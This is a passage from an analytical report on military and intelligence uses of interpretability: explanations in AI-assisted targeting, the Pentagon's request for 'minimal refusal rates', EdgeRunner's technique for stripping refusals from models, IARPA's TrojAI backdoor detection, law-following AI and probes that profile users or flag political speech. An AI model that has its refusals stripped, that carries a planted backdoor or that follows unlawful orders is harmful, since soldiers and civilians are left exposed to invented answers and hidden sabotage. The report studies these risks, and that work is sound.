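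### Newer explanations, similar trouble

Some newer results are more favourable. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts could see the concepts behind a model's answer and correct them. They were right 75% of the time, and 81.7% when they also had saliency maps. If the maps made no difference, a gain that large would still occur about one time in eleven, so the evidence is encouraging but weak. Lay participants benefited most from a more accurate model, and being able to correct its concepts could lead them to trust it too much.

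A study of medical images found a pattern closer to the invented vehicle example. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people checked whether a computer had aligned medical images correctly. They scored 54.7% on their own and 68.1% with an AI that gave explanations. They trusted the AI more when it gave explanations, but struggled to overrule it when it was wrong.

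Telling people when the machine tends to fail is a more promising approach. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted people's incomes with an AI's help. Information about the AI's performance improved their predictions, and information about its strengths and weaknesses helped them judge better when to trust it. A military could give its officers similar information by testing a detector on different kinds of terrain, without examining how it works inside.

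In *PAHD*, Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed a radar-image recogniser for commanding officers, with funding from the US Army's research laboratory. It shows the most likely vehicle types, their probabilities and a saliency map. In one example it mistook a T-72 tank for a BRDM-2 scout car, and the highlighted pixels were mostly on the ground around the tank. The researchers observed that the recogniser relied mainly on the vehicle and its shadow when it was right, and often on the background when it was wrong. They advise officers not to depend solely on the classifier when it has misclassified something.

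But an officer would have to infer from the map that this had happened, and Wijeratne and colleagues did not test whether officers can. In the tank example, the probabilities give a clearer warning, since the recogniser put the scout car at 26.64% and the tank at 25.42%.

### Tests on cadets and soldiers

People with military training may respond to advice differently from online workers. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2% for the public. Switches to a wrong AI answer occurred in 3.9% of all the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, and 9.0% of the public's.

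Some of the difference may come from skill at the task. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing. The estimates adjust for this, but perhaps not fully. The two surveys also took place three years apart.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than automation bias. That figure is probably too high. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, and the researchers count 516. Their total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. They define following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

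The cadets treated AI advice much like human advice. They were nearly twice as likely to change their decisions if the adviser, human or AI, was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training". In the experiment, this description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, although giving it weight would be sensible in real life.

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross tested explanations in two experiments with 2,015 members of the Israeli military, using a replica they had built of a decision-support system used in targeting. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap, Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*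 (2026). He and his colleagues found no automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. The explanations also led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

This is the most relevant experiment to date. It is good evidence that explanations can make soldiers more willing to act on an AI's advice, but weaker evidence that explanations improve their decisions. Closing the gap in trust between the AI and human officers is an improvement only if the AI deserves as much trust as the officers do. If it makes more mistakes than they do, the participants were right to be wary of it.

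The explanations may also have required little or no interpretability research. A reader's comment under Schneier's post describes them as three points of source data, intelligence that an army already holds. An attribution method could help choose which three items to display, but a programmer could display them without knowing how the model computes its output.

Other experiments have had differing results. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations in which researchers watched people make decisions about lethal force instead of asking them what they would do. The findings suggest that people may sometimes give an AI's data no weight. By contrast, the Houston Herald reports an experiment in which participants reversed their identification of a target about 58% of the time when an AI disagreed. How much people defer to an AI evidently depends heavily on the task and setting,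 so a result from one system may not apply to another.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The Israeli experiment is hard to reconcile with press reports about the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for attack. According to a summary of the article by Longreads (2024), the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had marked someone. One source said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just long enough to make sure the person was male. The army reportedly knew that the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

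*Black Box Warfare*, in a passage quoted under Schneier's post, says Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the first weeks. If that figure and the error rate are both right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking each target's sex would have caught only the women among them.

The army disputes this account. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Fortune could not verify the accounts of +972's unnamed sources. An army spokesman quoted by SpaceWar said that analysts must examine each target independently, and that an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve the target. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably wrong.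 They think the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

Both accounts could be partly true, since the army describes its rules and the sources describe what they did. Outsiders cannot check either account because the army has not given anyone access to its systems (IEMed, 2025). Regardless of how long the reviews took, Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

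If the reviews did take 20 seconds, an explanation would probably have changed few of them. Lavender gave each person a score, which could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed address or phone number, according to people who spoke to the Washington Post, as relayed by The Jerusalem Post. A careful analyst might object that people fleeing bombs change address often, but one with 20 seconds might read the list as three pieces of evidence against the person. Bansal's participants spent about 17 seconds on each review, and explanations made many of them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

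With more time, analysts could have checked the reasons. Completing 37,000 reviews takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. The longer reviews would take 20 analysts 39 days, working eight-hour shifts. An army could manage that, but it would have to strike more slowly.

An explanation might have been much more useful before the reviews began. An engineer who found that changes of address strongly affected the scores could have removed that factor or tested it on displaced families. Commanders could also have raised the score at which the system marked someone. A single decision of this kind would have affected thousands of cases, and people would have had more than 20 seconds to make it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

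### Does the law of war require an explanation?

Some lawyers think commanders need explanations regardless of how much the explanations improve accuracy. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military and must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but customary law contains similar duties.

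The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) calls for renewed emphasis on explainability in military AI. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* argues that military AI systems should provide explanations that people can understand, partly so that armed forces can comply with international law. A commander who doesn't know why a system picked a house cannot easily judge whether the choice was sound or what else to check before an attack.

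The argument also concerns responsibility after a mistake. *JUSTICE* lists accountability among the reasons for keeping people involved in decisions. To hold an officer to account fairly, investigators have to know what she saw and why she believed it. A stored explanation could help them tell a careless decision from a reasonable one based on a faulty model.

However, a commander has to verify facts about the target, and an explanation describes only the model. A saliency map centred on a gun barrel gives some reason to think the recogniser has found a tank, but it does not show whether the crew has surrendered. An explanation helps her verify the target mainly by showing which fact someone still has to check.

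Commanders also rely on human analysts whose brains nobody can inspect. They trust an analyst because of her record and because they can question her. A good test record might similarly justify trusting a machine, though commanders can't ask most targeting software follow-up questions. The comparison with analysts weakens the case for a strict legal duty to explain every recommendation, but the case for keeping the evidence behind each one remains strong.

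The most serious worry is that explanations will become a formality. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) apply Dan Davies's term "accountability sinks" to military targeting, meaning processes or technologies onto which people shift responsibility for outcomes. An explanation could easily become one. If an officer ticks a box to confirm that she has read it, she can cite that confirmation in her defence after a mistake, and her superiors can blame her. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgement risks becoming "increasingly procedural" when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

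Even honest and accurate explanations would not remove every harm. Shereshevsky is more worried about a large increase in lawful strikes than about automation bias. To illustrate, he compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. The law permits but does not require attacks on such targets, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike them all. Good explanations would weaken that restraint by helping officers approve lawful targets faster. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany suggest stricter limits on civilian harm in AI-assisted strikes as one possible response.

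An armed force could test whether its explanations are a formality. During exercises, it could slip targets it knows are wrong into the review queue, show explanations to half the reviewers, and count how many wrong targets each half rejects. If the reviewers who see explanations reject fewer, the explanations are doing harm, even if the reviewers like them.

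## What do militaries gain from reading and steering language models?

A military that buys software can try to change it, while an officer who reviews a strike has to take it as it is. Armed forces want a language model to answer questions about violence, warn them when it is unsure, contain no hidden fault that an enemy could trigger, and do what its operators intend. Interpretability methods might help with all of these by reading the model's activations, for example with a probe, or by steering them.

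### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Developers train commercial models to decline dangerous requests, and a question about explosives looks much the same whether a soldier or a terrorist types it. The Pentagon tried to reduce refusals by contract. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, described an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 contract that called for "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept obtained the document through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

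It is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to this. The company says that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract leaves it out. The Pentagon also calls the document a draft. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the wording, so there is little doubt that the Pentagon wanted it.

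The request doesn't show that anyone used interpretability. OpenAI could have reduced refusals by retraining the model, loosening external filters, or steering. The government redacted much of the document, and the published text doesn't specify a method. A customer as large as the Pentagon can also get help from the vendor's staff. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), an amendment dated 27 February lets OpenAI place engineers with military commands to help them use its system.

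### EdgeRunner's test of 34 models

The best public figures on refusals come from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for the military. Its paper, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 questions that US Army veterans wrote without help from AI. Among the public models, the share of questions answered ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 66.7% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model.

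These rates don't show how often a model would refuse a soldier's questions on an ordinary day, because the veterans chose questions that a model was likely to refuse. They were also supposed to choose common ones, but EdgeRunner has not released the set, so outsiders cannot judge how common the questions are. The company has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models serve soldiers badly.

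The scoring software searched each reply for stock phrases such as "I can't", and a second model sorted the flagged replies into refusals, evasions and admissions of ignorance. A vague or mistaken reply with no stock phrase would therefore have counted as an answer.

Some of the missing answers had little to do with what the models had learned. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned a blank for 12.8% of the questions, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to filters that a vendor could remove fairly easily. The non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions, and the reasoning version only 16.6%. A military customer could therefore raise the share of questions answered by about 40 percentage points by choosing the non-reasoning version, though it might lose some accuracy.

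### How much did interpretability add?

A technique that FitzGerald and colleagues trace to a 2024 interpretability paper raised the answer rate of one EdgeRunner model by 66.5 points and cost about 2% on other military tasks. This is probably the clearest published case of an interpretability finding changing how a military model behaves. The gain looks much smaller next to what a developer could get by other means:

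| Model | Veterans' 221 questions answered | 1,500 AI-written variants answered |
|---|---|---|
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 22.1% |
| EdgeRunner 20B with the technique | 69.5% | 82.0% |
| EdgeRunner Medium, without the technique | 63.7% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 86.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 58.1% | 72.5% |
| Google's Gemma 3 27B | 48.4% | 79.1% |

EdgeRunner made its Medium model by tuning Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral. On the veterans' questions, the 20B model with the technique answered 5.8 percentage points more than the Medium model did without it, or about 13 questions. On the AI-written variants, the Medium model answered more.

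The comparison is rough because the two military models were built on different base models. EdgeRunner built the 20B model on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions both before and after military tuning, so the tuning alone did not reduce its refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues did not test the original Mistral Small, so its military version may refuse less because of the tuning or because the original already did. They also don't compare the two military models' accuracy on military tasks, and the Medium model could be worse at some of them. For a developer with good reasons to keep a base model that refuses a lot, the technique would raise the share of questions answered by far more than 5.8 points.

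FitzGerald and colleagues consider the technique a stopgap. Pushing answer rates into the high 90s lowered performance on core tasks by 10% to 30%, a loss they call unacceptable. They would rather put a model through its later stages of training without the data that trains it to refuse soldiers. That takes more money and computing power but requires no interpretability. So the technique mostly saves time and money, and it would matter more to a small company than to the Pentagon.

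The Pentagon can also change suppliers. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work off Anthropic's models, including everything on the Maven Smart System. This followed a dispute over the limits the company wanted on military use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, now wants several models available at once because the leading one changes so often. That makes interpretability less useful to him, since engineers generally have to rebuild a probe or a steering vector for each new model.

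### Knowing when the model does not know

A model that answers nearly everything will also answer questions that can't be answered. EdgeRunner's study contains some incidental evidence of this. EdgeRunner had an AI model write a further 1,047 questions, many of which contained made-up terms or left out essential information. One asks about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without saying which carrier.

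A careful model should often have replied that it lacked the information. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast did so most often, for 12.4% of the questions. The EdgeRunner 20B model with its refusals reduced answered 76.0% of the set, and the share of its replies admitting a lack of knowledge rounds to zero. That share was only 0.1% beforehand, so the technique did not cause the weakness, which refusals had hidden. Without them, the model probably made up some of its answers, and a soldier would have no easy way to tell which.

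Information is often missing in combat. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from wars since 1945, then deleted between 20% and 80% of the sentences. The models' decisions became much worse. A commander would want a warning in such cases, not just a worse plan in the same confident tone.

A probe might warn users when a model is likely to be wrong. Researchers would train it on questions that the model gets right and questions that it gets wrong, and show the user an alert when a new question resembles the failures. A simpler method is to ask the same question several times and show an alert if the answers disagree. This works even on a rented model whose activations the customer cannot see. Ye and colleagues detected disguised vehicles in radar images in a similar way. A probe would add to this method only if it caught errors that repetition misses,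 such as a false statement that the model repeats every time. EdgeRunner tried neither method.

### Hidden backdoors

An enemy might plant a backdoor, or trojan, in a model before an armed force uses it, like the one triggered by the year 2024 in a code-writing model. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians, altered to label anyone wearing a military patch a civilian. Few armed forces could rule this out by controlling a model's whole development, since they build on other organisations' models and data.

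IARPA started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to find such backdoors in finished models. Testers trained large numbers of models, planted backdoors in some, and challenged research teams to identify which ones had them. In later rounds, the teams also tried to remove the backdoors.

The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main ways to detect backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but the oddities become too faint to detect in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It did best as the models grew, but it takes far more computing power. No method could remove a backdoor with certainty. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection obsolete for today's large language models,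 because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea.

The best detectors also did well partly because the test backdoors were reliable. In one round with language models, the top four teams perfectly separated clean models from altered ones when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Their scores fell on 12 models with less reliable triggers, in the worst case to roughly chance. An attacker who has many chances to use a trigger may not need it to work every time.

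The testers also tried two interpretability methods. They trained sparse autoencoders on a small question-answering model in which the word "playfully" triggered a backdoor. Some features matched recognisable ideas, such as quantities or music, but none clearly matched the backdoor. The active features shifted in texts containing "playfully", but also in texts containing a harmless control word. The test covered only one altered model and one clean one, so autoencoders might still work in other cases.

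Probes did much better. Across 40 altered language models, the typical probe scored 99.3% on AUROC, where guessing scores 50%, and the signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. Probes were close to perfect when the attacker had trained the model to respond immediately after the trigger, but averaged 86.5% when the response could come later.

However, Reese and colleagues trained each probe on examples that contained the trigger, and a defender who has such examples already knows about the backdoor. False alarms are also a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a military model receives a million prompts, ten of them with a trigger, and a probe catches all ten but also flags 1% of the rest. Analysts would have to find the ten real attacks among about 10,000 false alarms.

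TrojAI also found weaknesses that nobody had planted. An enemy who discovers a shortcut a model has learned, such as the radar networks' reliance on grass, can use it like a trigger. In an exploratory test, a satellite-image model performed very differently on military facilities photographed between 8 and 9 in the morning than on those photographed at other times. Looking for such flaws is useful even if no enemy has tampered with the model, and hospitals and power companies need the same protection. So far, though, there is much stronger evidence that these defences are needed than that they work for the largest models.

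### Does following the operator mean following the law?

Under AI Forge, DARPA is interested in steerable models because it wants them to do what their operators intend. Even a model that did this perfectly could help with something illegal, such as a war crime, if its operators intended it.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, warn that AI agents not designed to obey the law could threaten life, liberty and the rule of law, and they worry particularly about governments. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, partly because they fear punishment. Agents trained only for loyalty, which the researchers call "AI henchmen", have no such fear, so they may carry out orders that a person would have refused. Writing for Lawfare, a legal website, the researchers cite a hypothetical case from a Supreme Court dissent in which a president orders Navy commandos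 to kill a political rival. Such an order is less dangerous if someone in the chain of command can refuse it.

The Lawfare Institute's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes a proposed kind of AI that would refuse illegal orders and would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The second refusal matters a great deal in war. Given a lawful order to stop mortar fire from a town, a model that considers only the operator's goal might suggest flattening the town, which is illegal.

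The Pentagon insists that its software be available for "all lawful purposes" without further restrictions. The case for this policy is reasonable for a model that only answers questions, but much weaker for an agent that does the work of a whole staff, because each person the agent replaces could have refused an order. Supporters can argue that the law binds the people who give orders, and that nobody expects a rifle to check whether a shot is legal. A commander may also have information that the model lacks, and an enemy might provoke refusals on purpose, for example by spreading false reports that an ammunition store is a clinic.

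Models refuse openly criminal requests, but their current refusals are a poor substitute for legal judgement. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports a study by Mavi, Găitan and Coronado in which eight models received 322 prompts that invited violations of humanitarian law, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts. The paper calls this ability fragile, and models may still comply in longer conversations or when users deliberately try to get around the refusals.

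*WARBENCH* is a harder test because its legal problems are embedded in ordinary tactical ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused only 8.1%, but Claude's recommendations complied with the law slightly more often (92.0% against 88.5%). Across all nine models, the paper's own figures give a correlation of about 0.7 between refusal and compliance, mainly because the three smallest models rarely refused and complied less than 40% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the two are "completely decoupled". Better support for their view is that refusals seem to depend more on the topic than on the law. The three closed commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence was similar.

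The compliance scores themselves are somewhat uncertain. Military lawyers wrote the checklists, but three of the nine tested models did the marking.

Li and colleagues found that models broke the law mostly when they failed to identify that a rule applied. Small models sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. If that is the main cause, a force could reduce refusals without making a model's tactical advice less lawful, but this would need testing. EdgeRunner's figure of about 2% comes from tests on subjects such as combat medicine, logistics and vehicle maintenance, none of which is specifically about the law of war. The company says it wants to keep safety behaviours that don't hinder soldiers, but it did not report whether the altered model still refuses plainly illegal orders. It could check by running the prompts from Mavi's study alongside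 the veterans' questions.

There is some reason to expect that reducing refusals does hidden damage. When Li and colleagues compressed one small model to save memory, its score for tactical decisions fell by about 40%, but its legal compliance fell by three-quarters, from 31.0% to 7.5%. Compression is a different kind of change from reducing refusals, but the result shows that a change made for another purpose can harm legal judgement more than ordinary performance.

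Interpretability could also help enforce the law. If a model recommends bombing a hospital, a probe might show whether it failed to recognize the building as a hospital, or recognized it and recommended the strike anyway. Engineers would need to fix these two faults differently. No published military study has tried this. Having models reason before answering may be an easier remedy, since Li and colleagues found that models broke the law less often when they did so.

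Whoever trains a law-following model decides whose interpretation of the law it follows. A Pentagon model would presumably follow the Pentagon's lawyers. It might refuse a sergeant's unlawful request but still carry out an unlawful policy that those lawyers approved.

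## Does interpretability help surveillance and intelligence analysis?

An intelligence agency may want to know who wrote a message, or what a thousand messages have in common. Interpretability tools can extract this kind of information from a language model's activations. But the agency can also give the model the same text and ask it directly, so the tools help only where they work better than asking.

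### From computer-vision papers to surveillance patents

Published AI research reaches people who build surveillance systems. The best evidence is a 2025 study in *Nature* by Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues. They collected more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference, from 1990 to 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite those papers, according to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, *コンピューターサイエンス*, 2025).

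The researchers read 100 papers and 100 patents and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. For the rest of the collection, they used software to search for surveillance terms from a list they had drawn up, according to 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, an article about an earlier version of the study. By this measure, the number of papers that led to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, names Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the top three institutions behind this research.

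These numbers have limits. "Data about humans" includes the output of a pedestrian detector that stops a car from hitting someone. A patent shows that somebody thought an idea was worth protecting, but not that a police force bought it, and it may cite a paper only as background. The fivefold rise is in the count rather than the share, and the conference grew enormously over those decades.

Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) used a narrower definition and got a very different answer. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, they looked for papers whose title or abstract mentioned one of six tasks, such as recognising faces, following a person from camera to camera or counting a crowd. They found about 14,000 among 260,000 computer-vision papers from 2015 to 2019, or 5.5%. They call this count conservative, and it leaves out general-purpose tasks such as object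 detection, which appeared in about half of the 2019 papers.

Both figures can be right, because the 90% describes what a method can extract from an image and the 5.5% describes what the researchers said they were working on. Together they suggest that much of the research that ends up in surveillance had a different subject. That should worry interpretability researchers a little, since their methods are general-purpose too.

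Neither study counts interpretability papers separately, so neither can show how often they contribute to surveillance. Kalluri's sample also ends in 2020, before researchers began applying sparse autoencoders to language models. A direct test would match each paper about saliency maps or probes with another paper of the same age and a similar number of citations, then compare how many surveillance patents cite each group. Someone would then have to read the patents to see whether they use the technique or just mention it.

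### Reading a user's age, gender and wealth

The interpretability technique that most resembles surveillance began as a way to protect users. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a chatbot's internal representation of its user, so that the user could see and correct it. They used Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and probed for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

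To train the probes, they needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They had no such data from real people, so they asked GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to invent 13,900 conversations, each with a user of a given kind. After the user's last message they added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on) and recorded the model's activations at that point, a list *x* of 5,120 numbers. For each category, such as "adolescent", the probe computes

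p = σ(x · θ)

Here θ is a list of 5,120 weights that the probe learns from examples, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The dashboard shows the category with the highest value.

The probes were right between 94% and 98% of the time on invented conversations held out from training. Chen and colleagues then asked 19 people to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine with the chatbot. After six turns, the probes' guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. The researchers left out socioeconomic status because they had not asked participants about it. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

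The 78% is less impressive than it sounds because the participants were so similar. All 19 had at least a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. A program that labeled everyone a college-educated adult woman, regardless of the conversation, would have scored about 86%, assuming the two oldest participants were under 65. The study tested how people reacted to the dashboard, and the group was adequate for that, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the probes would profile strangers.

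The high scores on invented conversations have a different problem. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the same conversations. It counted short sequences of words and letters and used no language model.

| Attribute | Probe | Word and letter counts | Word and letter counts, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 88% |
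| Gender | 94% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | not tested |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 90% |

The probes score the same as the word-counting classifier on age, 2 points higher on gender, 1 point lower on education and 1 point higher on socioeconomic status. All four differences are within the margin of error. The last column shows that the classifier partly learned the writing style of the model that generated the conversations, which would not help with real people. The probes may have learned the same thing, but nobody has tested them this way.

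Garg cautions that the result doesn't prove that the model lacks an internal representation of its user. The invented users revealed their age or income in what they wrote because the models were instructed to make the attribute show, and almost any method would do well on such text. A better test would use conversations with real people who don't mention the attribute.

### Or simply asking

Language models are already good at guessing facts about strangers from ordinary posts. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), researchers gave GPT-4 Reddit comments and asked it to infer facts such as the writer's location, age, occupation and income. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time. It also inferred from the text alone many facts that human readers could work out only by looking at which forum a comment came from.

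Later systems do more of the work without supervision. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes agents, also built on GPT-4, that assemble profiles of Reddit users. Their accuracy ranged from 85% for the least confident guesses to 100% for the most confident, but this was judged by people and not confirmed by the users themselves. For the ten most identifiable users, the researchers could use the profiles to narrow down the possible matches on LinkedIn, where people post their careers under their real names.

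These percentages aren't comparable to those for the probes, because the people, the attributes and the number of possible answers all differ. But they show how much an agency can do without training data of its own or access to a model's activations. An investigator can ask about any attribute, including one nobody thought of in advance, whereas a probe detects only the attribute it was trained on.

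A police analyst might also want reasons for a system's guesses about a person. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guesses personal attributes from someone's posts and links its guesses to the posts that support them. On a test covering eight attributes, it was right 86.7% of the time, within two points of strong profilers that work from the text alone, and it cited evidence for more than 98% of its guesses. Khan and colleagues want to help people find and rewrite the few posts that give them away. An analyst could use the same citations to check a guess before acting on it, or to persuade a superior who would have dismissed an unexplained one. The citations are explanations in the everyday sense, and the system produces them by organising the posts as a graph, without examining the inside of the model.

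Probes still have a few possible advantages. For example, an agency could use a probe to guess someone's immigration status if the model refuses to. But the agency could also avoid the refusal by choosing a more compliant model, as the Pentagon can for questions about weapons.

The more basic difficulty is that a probe of this kind shows how the model has classified a person, whether or not the classification is correct. That is useful to someone who wants to know why a chatbot is talking down to her. One man in the dashboard study kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the display showed that the model had classified him as a woman. An intelligence agency would need to know his actual gender, so the model's error would be of no use to it. There is no publicly documented case of an agency using probes to profile people.

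### Sorting large collections of text

Sparse autoencoders look more promising for intelligence work, because an analyst often doesn't know what she is looking for. In 2025 researchers began to use them for general data analysis, to compare collections of text and suggest hypotheses about how they differ.

Suppose an agency has 10,000 messages from a town in March and another 10,000 from April. An engineer runs each message through a language model and then through the autoencoder, which returns a list of feature strengths. He counts how many messages activate each feature in each month and sorts the features by how much the count changed. One feature was active in 200 messages in March and 900 in April. An analyst reads the messages that activated it most strongly and sees that they are all about borrowing vehicles, which gives her a hypothesis she did not start with.

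She could instead have given a language model 50 messages from each month and asked what had changed. Only about one message from March and four or five from April would mention vehicles, and the model might well overlook them. It would do better if it read all 20,000 messages and listed the topics of each, but that takes more computing, and it may have to read everything again to answer a new question. She can store the autoencoder's lists and search them as often as she likes. Ordinary search software can also store a numerical summary of each message, but people usually can't interpret the individual numbers.

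The likely gains are lower cost and better detection of rare patterns, but there would also be many false leads. An autoencoder with 8,192 features, the number Sharma used for aircraft, would produce about 410 differences between two identical towns if the engineer accepted any difference with a one-in-twenty probability of occurring by chance. A stricter threshold would remove most of these, but also some real changes.

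The labels are less reliable, because features can look more meaningful than they are, as they did in the satellite and backdoor experiments. An analyst who trusted the label "borrowing vehicles" without reading the messages could end up with a list of people discussing a car-sharing scheme.

Researchers could compare the methods directly by hiding a known change in a large collection of messages and timing how long analysts take to find it using a sparse autoencoder, a language model or ordinary search. As with probes, no public record shows an intelligence agency using sparse autoencoders on text.

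### Watching conversations for political speech

AI companies want to know when someone is using a chatbot to plan an attack. A probe can monitor for this with little extra computation because it uses activations the model already computes to reply. A model like the one in the dashboard study does roughly 13 billion multiplications for each word or piece of a word. A probe adds 5,120, or about one for every 2.5 million. Using a second model of the same size to read the conversation would roughly double the computation.

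The same method can also be used to detect content that isn't dangerous. An engineer trains the probe on conversations that somebody has sorted into two groups, and if one group contains complaints about the government, the probe is trained to detect them. The safety team's software for collecting activations, setting thresholds and sending alerts would need few changes.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day and 1,000 of them criticise the government (these numbers are also invented). A probe that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce 950 correct alerts and about 20,000 false ones. False alerts would far outnumber correct ones, as they would with backdoors, but the operator could have a language model read only the 21,000 flagged conversations, which would reduce the amount of careful reading by about 98%. A government that mainly wanted to frighten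 people might skip this second step.

Tools that need less computing power can also do the first step. Garg's classifier based on word and letter counts did as well as the probes on invented conversations, and a censor could run a similar one on messages from any source. Probes should have a bigger advantage when people express the same thing in different words. Garg also re-examined published probes that tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were right about Spanish–English translations 97% of the time, while a classifier trained on the wording alone was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. A probe trained on open criticism of a prime minister might similarly recognise sarcasm about a president, but no published test shows whether it would.

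(These truth probes are not lie detectors for interrogators. They show whether a statement agrees with what the model has learned, and the model has learned nothing about where a particular suspect was on Tuesday.)

The company that runs the chatbot, or a government that can give it orders, would benefit most. An agency with many intercepted messages would first have to run them all through a model to get the activations, and also asking the model a short question about each message would take little more computation.

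No public evidence shows that any government monitors political speech with probes. The documented cases rely on other tools. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* reports that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug code meant to monitor social media for human rights demonstrations and report them to the Chinese authorities. The operators also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and translate announcements of protests. Years earlier, the US National Security Agency's SKYNET programme had analysed the communications records of 55 million people to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. Neither case depended on knowing how a neural network works inside.

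### Personal data in commercial models

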